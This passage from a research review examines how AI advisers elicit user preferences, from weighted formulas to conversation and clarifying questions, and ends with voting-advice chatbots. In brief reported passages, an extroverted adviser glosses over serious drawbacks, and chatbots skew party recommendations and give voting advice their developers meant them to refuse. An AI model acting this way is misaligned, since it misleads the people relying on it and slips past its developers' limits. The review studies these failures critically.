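For example, *Constraint-Aware Conversational Job Recommendation in Code-Mixed Low-Resource Settings* (2026) describes a system that ranks vacancies with a single set of weights for six criteria. Relevance to the search gets 0.367 and salary gets 0.055. The weights come from pairwise comparisons that easily pass the usual consistency check, which shows only that the comparisons agree with each other. The system would still weight salary at 0.055 for a jobseeker who cares mainly about pay. It also scales salary from the worst-paid vacancy to the best-paid, so the weight's meaning changes with the list, as happened when the $3,200 flat appeared.

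Errors in the scores can matter just as much. If B's 25-minute commute is an off-peak estimate and it takes 30 minutes at rush hour, B loses $90 a month in value and falls $50 behind both of the other flats.

The list of attributes may also leave something out, such as a renter's sister who lives near A and helps with the baby. *CritLens* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts the attributes and weights, which people can then review. The researchers included the review partly because models' comparisons can depend on the order and length of the options.

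Software can at least show how much a mistake in the weights would matter. *HugSelect* (2026), a tool for choosing between AI models, raises and lowers the weights by 20% and shows whether the ranking changes. For the renter, raising the rent weight by 20% puts A first, and lowering it by 20% puts C first. If the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2, B ranks first only when the rent weight is between 0.45 and 0.54. A renter who knew this would have good reason to visit all three flats before deciding.

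## Experiments on how people convey preferences to a model

Software can apply the renter's priorities correctly only if the renter communicates them. They could write instructions, answer a model's questions, rate the attributes or choose between example flats. Researchers have compared these methods by having each person use one of them, then measuring how often a model correctly predicts what that person will choose next.

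### Written instructions or past choices

Ellis and Huang ran the most careful of these comparisons. Their agents predicted 74% of people's lottery choices from earlier choices and 71% from written instructions. Participants first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, of which two were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people treat risk. They could look back at these choices while writing their instructions. They then made 13 more choices without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. Their bonus could depend on a decision by either agent, so careless instructions could cost them money.

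The researchers also tested agents with other information:

| Basis for the prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Their choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from their 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

An agent given no information about the person was right 65% of the time. Adding the person's instructions raised this by only six percentage points, and adding their choices raised it by nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. Easy pairs revealed less because one lottery was usually much better than the other.

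The economic formula, an explicit preference model that estimates each person's risk aversion, did as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on this narrow task when both used the same choices.

People can convey these preferences in words, but most didn't include enough relevant detail. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and included much more about expected value. An assistant could therefore ask a person to make a few choices, draft a description of their preferences from those choices, and let them correct it.

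The design may have exaggerated the advantage of choices. Most of the final 13 pairs were slight variations on the first 13, so an agent given the earlier choices had already seen people answer almost the same questions. But Ellis and Huang also excluded six people whose instructions were completely uninformative, which favored instructions in the comparison.

The experiment tests only part of the question of whether structured elicitation works better than conversation. The written instructions lacked the follow-up questions of a dialogue, and people chose between lotteries instead of stating weights.

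### Whether people know which method suits them

Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Luck could explain almost all of this variation, so it is weak evidence that different people need different methods. The two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the test questions, or about three per person. If choices had the same small advantage for everyone, luck on those few questions would make choices look better for about 47% of people and instructions for 31%, with 22% tied.

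Some of the differences are probably real. Someone might take $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second decision is the first with every chance divided by four, so under standard theory the person should choose the same way in both. Instructions worked about as well as choices for people who showed none of the four inconsistencies the researchers tested for. Choices were about seven points better for people who showed all four, whose preferences may be harder to put into words.

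Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, which was not significantly better than chance. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because one or two questions often decided which agent did better. Participants' beliefs about the agents are more revealing. Those who picked the instructions agent expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the choices agent were right that it would do better, but greatly overestimated by how much.

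When instructions and past choices pointed to different options, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that this difference reflects how the companies train their models, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause.

Each question had two possible answers, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 25% of questions, so a three-point gap means the choices were right in about 56% of those cases. Claude therefore leaned towards the slightly less reliable source. A bigger problem is that the person wouldn't know which source their assistant had followed. An assistant could instead point out the conflict and ask the person about it.

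### Letting the model ask

Much of the work on models that ask open questions goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Their approach is called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes, then predicted their answers to new cases about which articles they would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

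Some participants answered open-ended questions from GPT-4, answered yes-or-no questions from it, or judged examples it generated. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For articles only, two more groups labelled existing examples, which were picked at random for one group and selected for variety for the other. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method.

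GATE did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Chance alone would produce about five wins, so the overall count is weak evidence. The results for particular methods are more useful. Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral topic. For articles, open-ended questions clearly beat labelling examples. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less.

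For email addresses, the written paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than no information did. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A question with a concrete example could have revealed this mismatch. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated ones, which worked fairly well for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions.

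Handa and colleagues later changed how the questions are chosen by using a statistical model to select them in OPEN. Their work also provides the closest existing comparison between explicit weights and open questioning. OPEN's combination of pairwise questions and learned weights did better than using GPT-4 both to ask open-ended questions and to make the predictions.

However, these two versions differed in both their questions and how they made predictions. Open-ended questions did better when GPT-4 made all the predictions, so OPEN's advantage seems to come from how it used the answers. A system that combined open-ended questions with explicit weights might do better still. OPEN also depended on GPT-4's wording. When 39 people used another version in which they had to interpret the raw comparisons themselves, the system learned much less about their preferences.

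In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) trained a model to ask better questions and avoid irrelevant ones, and reported a 9.32% improvement on standard elicitation tasks. But even well-chosen questions may not reveal what a person will decide.

### A longer conversation

A longer conversation doesn't necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour. It asked ten broad questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

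GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Giving everyone the most common answer scored 40.7%. For 26 participants, the researchers also replaced the tailored follow-up questions with four fixed ones, which made almost no difference (40.2% with tailored questions, 39.4% with fixed ones).

The interviews usually lacked the information needed to predict people's answers. Another model checked 453 wrong predictions and found that in 85% of them, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. The transcripts did improve predictions of people's personality type, but knowing that someone is cautious doesn't reveal which of two obligations they would break.

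This is a poor test of conversation as a way to give advice, because the interviewer didn't ask about the dilemmas. Interviews can help when they cover relevant topics. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found that interviews improved a model's predictions of people's own answers.

Tailoring the questions may add little. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared adaptive interviews, in which a model tailored its questions, with fixed-question interviews in a study of 317 people in the market for windows and doors. Both kinds of interview led to more accurate predictions of each person's reactions to advertisements than demographic information alone, but the adaptive interviews did no better than the fixed ones. According to Su and colleagues, the fixed interviews had no follow-up questions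 at all, which makes this result more striking.

### Stated importance

Simple ratings or rankings of how important each attribute is predict people's choices poorly, so they may not be a good alternative if open conversation misses what drives people's decisions.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people choose which of two emails they would rather have AI help them write. The emails varied in how urgent they were, how much effort they took to write, how important the other person was and whether they were routine. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no relation to which emails they picked, while effort had the strongest.

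Weights based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour. The gap between the first two is nine choices. People ranked urgency and effort almost level, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a complete inversion of preferences. Each method seems to have used one set of weights for everyone, so the study didn't test whether a person's ranking predicted that person's own choices.

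A larger study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), did use each person's own ratings. It analysed data from 1,396 people who had rated how important it was for an AI to be factual, creative, safe and so on, and had then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models. A formula that used the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of pairs of responses in the right order. None of the four ways the researchers tried of adding people's importance ratings produced a detectable improvement. Adding concrete feedback, such as comments asking for shorter or longer answers, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11 points.

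The survey had two weaknesses also found in other research on weights. People rated nearly everything as important, with averages of 87 to 90 out of 100 for good writing, factual accuracy and helpfulness. The survey also left out response length, which was more strongly related to people's scores than any other feature the researchers measured.

The ratings still carried some information, since people who considered an attribute relatively important gave higher scores to models that other participants had found strong on it. But they were too vague to predict which response someone would prefer. Comments about length were more specific, and people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length later.

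People's past behaviour predicted their preferences no better. Personal weights learned from their other conversations lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, perhaps because the typical participant had only six conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) later brought back 530 people from the same dataset to try models trained on their own preferences. Chen and colleagues report that this training was only marginally better than using everyone's preferences together.

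These results count against having people rate how important an attribute is in the abstract, but not against structured elicitation in general, because neither survey had people say what they would give up to move from the worst level of an attribute to the best.

### Correcting the model's guesses

People may find it easier to correct an estimate than to produce one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model identified ten attributes for each domain, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Participants then made 20 choices. After each choice, some saw statements about what it implied, such as that they loved action.

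One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows how much these corrections improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen, compared with predictions from the same attributes and choices alone. It also shows how much people preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, where zero means no preference.

| Task | Type of correction | Change in accuracy | Preference for corrected summary |
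|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Corrections improved accuracy in three of the four cases. This is some of the best evidence from real people that it is worth showing users an explicit model of their preferences. Corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices, so a renter who has compared two flats would probably gain more from correcting the assistant than one who has compared twenty.

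The attributes themselves helped even more. Without any corrections, a model that used the ten named attributes was 8.1 points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films than one that used ten random combinations of features. The language model may therefore have helped most by identifying what was worth measuring.

### Questions people like

The film experiment also shows that satisfaction can mislead. People who kept or removed statements strongly preferred the corrected summary, even though their corrections hadn't made the predictions more accurate. (The two measures don't describe exactly the same model, because the summaries used settings chosen before the study, while the researchers tuned the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards.) Similarly, in OPEN's study, people who answered GPT-4's pairwise questions felt that the questions had covered their preferences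 well, but felt this much less after seeing the test articles.

In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied when an assistant should ask about attributes and when it should show examples. They gave 328 people eight scripted conversations, in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to specific, and had them pick the response they liked best in each. When the wishes were vague, most participants preferred questions about attributes, such as what kinds of film the user enjoyed. As the wishes became more specific, more participants preferred a choice between particular items.

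This order makes sense for renters too. Someone who has just started looking can say whether they need a second bedroom, but may not be able to choose between two flats until they know the area. Later, comparing real flats makes the tradeoffs concrete. But the participants judged questions in someone else's conversation, and the study didn't test whether asking in this order helps an assistant predict what a person will choose.

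Xia and colleagues then built a film recommender with separate modules for asking questions, making recommendations and general chat, and compared it with a version without those modules. The simpler version put the right film in its top ten 33.5% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the full system. The full system was better at identifying which of two responses people had preferred, with 60.4% correct compared with 52.5%.

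### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either a weighted-attribute procedure or open chat with the same model, then judged both methods by the people's own later decisions. OPEN comes closest, but its participants never stated any weights. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) had 12 people try both on-screen controls and ordinary prompts, but it examined their control over a model's output, not whether they got good advice.

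A proper trial would need at least three groups, all using the same model and the same list of options:

| Group | How the model learns the person's priorities | How it picks an option |
|---|---|---|
| Open chat | Conversation | The model decides |
| Chat with a calculator | Conversation, after which the model states the weights it inferred | Software applies the weights |
| Structured elicitation | Questions about how much the person would give up for each improvement | Software applies the weights |

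If the experiment had only the first and last groups, a difference between them could come from either the questions or the arithmetic. The middle group would separate the two. Everyone should be able to add attributes, since a form that leaves out the renter's sister would put the structured group at a disadvantage. The researchers should also test the model without letting it ask anything, because models that know nothing about a person often predict their choices almost as well as models that have information about them.

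The options, such as headphones, would need to involve real tradeoffs. Participants should also receive what they choose, plus whatever is left of a fixed budget, so that mistakes leave them worse off.

Deciding how to score the advice would be harder. Testing people only on choices between two products, or only on prices, could favour a method that used the same kind of question. The researchers could use both tests, a few days later and without showing the recommendation again. They could also offer people a swap after a few weeks of using the product. If someone then turns down a better-scoring pair of headphones, that is evidence that doesn't depend on how they were questioned at the start.

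The trial would also have to be much larger than most of these studies. If people varied as much as they did in Ellis and Huang's experiment, it would need roughly 400 people in each of two groups to detect a three-point difference in accuracy between them. OPEN had about 40 per group, and GATE had 20 to 30.

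## How being questioned changes the way people treat advice

People usually like advisers that ask questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two Google assistants. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other was trained to ask clarifying questions about details the person had left out. People found the questioning assistant more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they were no more likely to say they would choose it next time. It also had a different screen layout, so the questions may not be the only reason people found it more helpful.

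The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct or whether people checked them. In an earlier round of interviews, one participant felt more confident because the assistant asked for more information before answering. That confidence is justified only if the answer is better. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. An adviser could therefore ask good questions and give better advice on average, but still leave some people worse off because they stopped looking for its mistakes.

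### Two questions and a planted mistake

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested for this effect. Each of the 180 participants consulted an assistant about three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as buying earbuds or renting a flat in Chicago. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Each question offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback.

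In the Chicago scenario, for example, rent, heating and hot water together could cost no more than $1,550 a month. The assistant might ask whether the participant preferred more room with a longer ride home or less room with a shorter ride. If they chose more room, the assistant would recommend 780 square feet for $1,490 in total when its answer was correct. When its answer was flawed, it would recommend 820 square feet for $1,490 plus $105 for heating and hot water, which is $45 over the limit.

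Every answer combined three parts that the researchers had prepared in advance. Each part had its own requirement, and the two questions covered two of the parts. Where the assistant had asked a question, the answer followed the participant's choice. Otherwise, it followed one of the two options at random. Each participant received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. The list of requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the mistake by checking the answer against it.

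| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed answers whose mistake the participant pointed out | 38% | 30% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

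All these differences were statistically significant except the one in mistakes pointed out. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied. Of these people, 81% agreed that the questions had made them trust the answer more, but their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's.

The effect depended on what the questions had covered. When the mistake was in a part people had answered a question about, they accepted 60% of flawed answers and pointed out the mistake in 23% of cases. When the mistake was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and pointed it out in 37% of cases. That 37% is almost the same as for people who had answered no questions, which suggests that the questions made people less alert mainly on the topics they covered.

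The rise in acceptance of flawed answers from 39% to 52% probably overstates the loss of alertness. People could also ask for changes as a matter of taste, and those who hadn't been questioned had more reason to, because the answers they received were based on random options. They made such requests for 19% of answers, compared with 11% among people who had been questioned. Someone who rejected an over-budget flat only because they wanted a shorter ride home would still count as having rejected a flawed answer.

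People told correct answers from flawed ones about as well with the questions as without them. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. The questions made people more likely to accept both kinds of answer. Some of that increase was an improvement, because the correct answers suited people better after the questions.

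Whether asking questions is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose 20% of its answers break a requirement. At these acceptance rates, people would accept a flawed answer in about 8 of 100 consultations if the assistant asked nothing, and in about 10 of 100 if it asked questions. To offset this, the questions would have to reduce the share of flawed answers by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. Questions about taste won't do that by themselves, because the model already had the requirement it broke.

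The participants had nothing at stake, and someone about to sign a lease would presumably check more carefully. But real assistants also make mistakes that are harder to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. People may also overestimate how carefully they check. Of the 180 participants in the main study, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

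The experiment used structured questions with fixed options and had no free-form condition, so it can't show whether open conversation would make people more or less careful. Participants also didn't see weights or a calculated score, which might make an answer look more authoritative or give people something specific to dispute.

### Feeling understood by an adviser that ignores the answers

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations for their results. People may treat a topic as settled once they have answered the assistant's question about it, or they may look less closely at a recommendation that visibly follows their own choice. Familiarity with the topic could also explain some of the faster reading, but not why people felt less need to double-check.

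Researchers could separate the explanations by asking people questions and then ignoring their answers. An earlier study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), did something similar. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people to play invented investors and analysed results from 60. Each participant read a short story that implied three investment preferences, such as a liking for regular dividends. They then answered a language model's questions about these preferences in open conversation, discussed four shares with it, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each.

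In one half of the study, participants tried two advisers. Both asked about preferences, but only one had access to the answers when discussing the shares. Participants' rankings had an average correlation with a financial expert's of 0.31 with that adviser and 0.11 with the other, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Yet participants rated the two almost equally for understanding their needs, giving 5.7 out of 7 to the adviser that used their answers and 5.8 to the one that didn't.

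This suggests that being asked may be enough to make people feel understood. The study can't confirm this, because every adviser in it asked questions. The participants were also role-playing, and might have noticed more if the preferences had been their own.

The model was fairly good at finding out what two of the three investors wanted. It identified 78% of the growth investor's preferences, the same as a human expert, and 82% of the cautious investor's, compared with the expert's 89%. For the investor who took risks on undervalued companies, it identified 53%, compared with 89% for the expert and 50% for guessing. The expert spoke to three people per investor, so one more mistake would have lowered any of the expert's scores by 11 points.

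Some of the model's errors arose because participants confused technical terms, such as growth shares and value shares, and others because they contradicted themselves. For example, an investor might want companies that sell non-essential goods but also ask for shares that aren't sensitive to the economy, although demand for non-essentials falls in a recession. In cases like this, the model was more likely to record a preference the person didn't have. The model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), and current ones would probably do better. But even an adviser that understood the investor perfectly couldn't satisfy both wishes, so it needs to point out the conflict and ask which matters more.

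People who used the adviser that drew on their answers made worse decisions when it misread their preferences. When it understood at least two of the three preferences, the correlation between their ranking of the shares and the expert's was 0.48. When it understood one or none, the correlation was −0.23, so people tended to rank unsuitable shares above suitable ones. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the adviser steered these people towards the wrong investments, but the averages imply that there were only about seven such sessions. A participant who misunderstood the investor's story could also have misinformed the adviser and then ranked the shares badly without any steering.

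The other half of the study compared two adviser personalities. Participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7), although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to skip over serious drawbacks. With about 30 people, the gap in rankings could be due to chance, but there was no sign that people could tell which adviser had helped them more. Similarly, in medical trials, exercises that made patients' choices more consistent with their values didn't always reduce decisional conflict.

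### People who thought better without the assistant

Questions can also affect how carefully people think about what they want. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Taiwanese website for advance care planning, in which people decide which life-sustaining treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. One of its three AI assistants interviews users about their values, another answers medical questions, and the third goes through the consequences of each option before users decide.

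Twelve people tried the website with and without the assistants. Eleven preferred having them, and people wrote an average of 358 words with them, compared with 88 without. One participant would probably have accepted every treatment, but chose to refuse them all after learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. Questions about values alone might not have changed this person's decision, because the change came from learning a medical fact.

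Two participants found it easier to explore their values without the assistant. One liked seeing all the questions at once, which gave them a sense of the whole process. The other felt an urge to reply quickly in the chat and had more of an inner dialogue when filling in the form. A third participant got stuck on the follow-up questions. In a separate usability test, one person had avoided the skip button because they felt bad about not responding after the website had answered them.

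A form may avoid this drawback of conversation. If people construct their preferences while answering, a polite or hasty reply can be recorded as what they value. Hsu and colleagues plan to tell users the goal of each discussion and possibly add a progress bar. Letting people see all the questions beforehand and return to them later would address the complaints more directly.

Another participant became less confident because the assistant made them realise they didn't fully understand their options. Hsu and colleagues treat this as a reason to make the assistant more empathetic. But if the participant didn't understand their options, losing confidence was the right response and may have been more useful than reassurance. The study can't settle this because it relied on participants' own ratings and didn't test their knowledge or whether their decisions fitted their values.

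### Getting people to check

People shouldn't have to find the mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, because software can add $105 to $1,490 and compare the result with $1,550. The researchers suggest that assistants run extra checks on the topics they have asked about, since people examine those least, but haven't tested this. Automatic checks would also miss some errors, such as a wrong rent in the listing or the renter forgetting to mention the sister who helps with the baby.

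People are better at rejecting bad advice when its mistakes are easy to see. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants never accepted a wrong answer when the explanation made the error as obvious as possible. Ordinary written explanations were less effective. A line reading "your limit: $1,550; total cost: $1,595" would probably help a renter spot a bad recommendation better than a paragraph about why the flat suits them.

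An assistant could also show the preferences it has inferred and let the person correct them. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, corrections usually improved predictions. But when people corrected a summary about films by keeping or removing statements, the new version predicted their choices no better. They still preferred it and rated the predictions based on it as more accurate. Editing a summary can therefore create the same false reassurance as answering questions.

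The study also suggests that an assistant shouldn't treat every correction as final. For moral dilemmas, the model predicted best when it gave people's corrections less weight than it had during the sessions. But it would be hard to defend discounting what someone said without telling them. If a renter changes "$18 a minute" to "$10 a minute" after repeatedly choosing expensive flats near work, the assistant should point out the conflict.

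Editing an AI's plan can make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an AI agent doing tasks such as making payments and booking flights, and about half of them could edit its plans first. Their edits improved the worst plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the average scores of three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also didn't help people judge which plans to trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that a model can gain people's trust by refining its own plan, without planning any better.

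Plans for making a payment can have wrong steps. The renter is the authority on what a minute is worth to them, but they still need to understand the number they are editing. "You would pay $360 a month more to save 20 minutes" is easier to judge than a commute weight of 0.3, and the renter can compare it with their budget.

The assistant could also show the runners-up. For the renter who values a square foot at $1.20, it could recommend flat B and add that A would be better if a minute were worth less than $16, and C if it were worth more than $22. People can use this sensitivity check without knowing anything about weights.

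The closest evidence is mixed. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people, most of them advised by an AI, choose exercises for fictional characters. Some saw reasons for the AI's choice, while others saw why it was better than the exercise people would probably have picked. When they later chose without help, those who had seen the comparison got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen only the reasons. But both groups followed wrong advice 58% of the time.

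Making people choose before they saw the advice didn't help in this experiment either, and those people followed 59% of the wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research which found that choosing first does reduce overreliance, although people dislike it. Their comparisons always supported the AI's choice. Telling the renter when A or C would be the better choice might have a different effect, because it gives them a reason to doubt the recommendation.

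Zheng and colleagues suggest asking another question after the answer, so that people reconsider their requirements. For the renter, the question could be whether a minute of commuting is worth between $16 and $22. Adding a third group to their experiment that gets such a question after each recommendation would show whether it makes people more careful or only makes them feel even better understood.

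## Evidence from systems in use

Choosing a party is one of the few decisions for which the public can already consult either a structured questionnaire or a chatbot. The questionnaire is usually a voting advice application, a website that asks people for their views on policies and shows which parties share them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland et al., 2025) reports that people used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat 14.8 million times before the 2024 European Parliament election. Chatbots appeal more to younger voters. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for political advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

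### How a questionnaire picks a party

A voting advice application shows the user a series of statements, and the user agrees, disagrees or stays neutral. The designers already have each party's position on the same statements, and a matching rule scores each party by comparing its positions with the user's answers. Many applications also let users mark some statements as more important. This is an additive value model in which the parties are the options and the statements are the attributes.

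Suppose the rule gives a party two points for the same answer as the voter, one point for an answer one step away and none for the opposite answer:

| Statement | Voter | Party X | Party Y | Points for X | Points for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a nuclear power station | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 2 | 0 |
| Raise the minimum wage | Agree | Agree | Neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Cut income tax | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | 0 | 1 |
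| Lower the motorway speed limit | Disagree | Agree | Neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Make museums free | Agree | Disagree | Agree | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | **4** | **5** |

Party Y comes first, but any of three small changes would put X ahead. If the rule counted only identical answers, X would win by 2 to 1. If the designers left out the statement about museums, X would win by 4 to 3. The voter controls only the third change, marking nuclear power as counting double, which would make X win by 6 to 5.

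The same choices affect real applications. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, conclude from earlier comparisons of matching rules that the choice of rule is sure to affect the advice. They also repeat a long-standing criticism that designers, by selecting the statements, decide in advance which issues matter. Designers can also weight issues without meaning to. If six of 30 statements are about immigration and two are about housing, immigration counts three times as much unless the user changes the weights.

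Users can also distort the result by choosing the wrong button. A leaflet from Utrecht University explains that "neutral" counts as an opinion, while "no opinion" removes the statement from the calculation. Under the rule in the table, someone who clicks "neutral" on a statement they don't understand gives extra points to parties in the middle. Zhu told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, that people who come across unfamiliar concepts in Wahl-O-Mat click at random.

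### The Dutch regulator's test

In October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority compared four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting advice applications. The authority describes its method in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It used statements from the two applications to build voter profiles, each fitted to one party. It then gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the top three parties, and checked whether the advice matched the party each profile was built to fit. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

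The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that in over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's right-wing Party for Freedom (PVV) or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. The outgoing parliament had 15 parties, so if each had the same number of profiles, a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have put one of these two first about 13% of the time.

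Four smaller parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first in the chatbots' advice, even when a profile exactly matched their views. The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV for most right-wing conservative ones, and almost never recommended parties in the centre. The authority calls this pattern a vacuum-cleaner effect.

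This test didn't compare structured elicitation with conversation, so its result doesn't show that structured elicitation works better. The authority gave the chatbots finished profiles made from the questionnaires' own statements, so they never had to find out what a voter wanted. The difference must come from how each system then matched profiles to parties. StemWijzer and Kieskompas look up each party's position in a database and apply a fixed rule. The chatbots had to work out the parties' positions from training data and web pages, which the authority warns may be wrong or outdated, and then do the matching.

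The test also used the questionnaires as the standard for judging the chatbots. A profile built from a party's answers will always match that party in the database, so the test couldn't have revealed a badly chosen statement or a mistaken party position. Some trials of medical exercises are circular in the same way. This circularity does little to excuse the chatbots' errors, since someone who agrees with the Christian Democrats on every statement should at least see them on the list.

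### Missing knowledge or a lean towards certain parties

Some of the chatbots' errors probably come from missing or inaccurate information about parties' positions. Atkinson and Saproza cite research by Batzner and colleagues in which models did poorly at reproducing German parties' own answers to Wahl-O-Mat.

Local elections make the problem worse, because there is less reliable information about local parties. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that an AI-generated voting aid was recommending parties that weren't standing. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026) includes the interior minister's replies to parliament, which mention keus.nl, a Claude-based voting aid that its founder later took offline. The minister blamed the underlying models, which predict plausible text without relying on validated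 election information or local manifestos. Adding a questionnaire to such a model wouldn't supply that information.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain why the errors favoured two parties, since random errors would have been spread more evenly. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch test, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots pick a party that seems safe on the voter's side of politics and fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. The chatbots may also have favoured the best-known parties, since forecasters expected the same two to win the most seats. But the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage, surprisingly often too. The University of Copenhagen (2026) likewise reports that chatbots tend to favour certain Danish parties when people ask how to vote.

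Another possibility is that nobody tried to make this advice accurate. Atkinson and Saproza quote a 2024 statement from OpenAI that ChatGPT had instructions not to recommend candidates, even if users asked directly. The Dutch authority found that companies' measures against voting advice often fail, in which case the chatbot gives advice that its developer wanted it to refuse to give.

A fairer test would give the chatbots the questionnaires' database of party positions. This would show whether their lean towards two parties comes mainly from missing knowledge or from how they match voters to parties. Researchers could then have voters explain their views in conversation, to see how much that adds to the errors.

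Wahl.Chat, a chatbot launched before Germany's 2025 election, already supplies some of the missing knowledge. It draws on party manifestos and tells users when it can't find a party's position. Michel Schimpf, who launched it, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that he thought this made it less biased, but that determined users could still push it toward biased answers.

### Gemini against a weighted formula

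Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini 3 Flash on real voters' preferences instead of invented profiles, using survey answers from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person gave a position from 1 to 11 on each of three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate against economic growth) and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini received the answers in files of 20 people each and recommended a party for each person.

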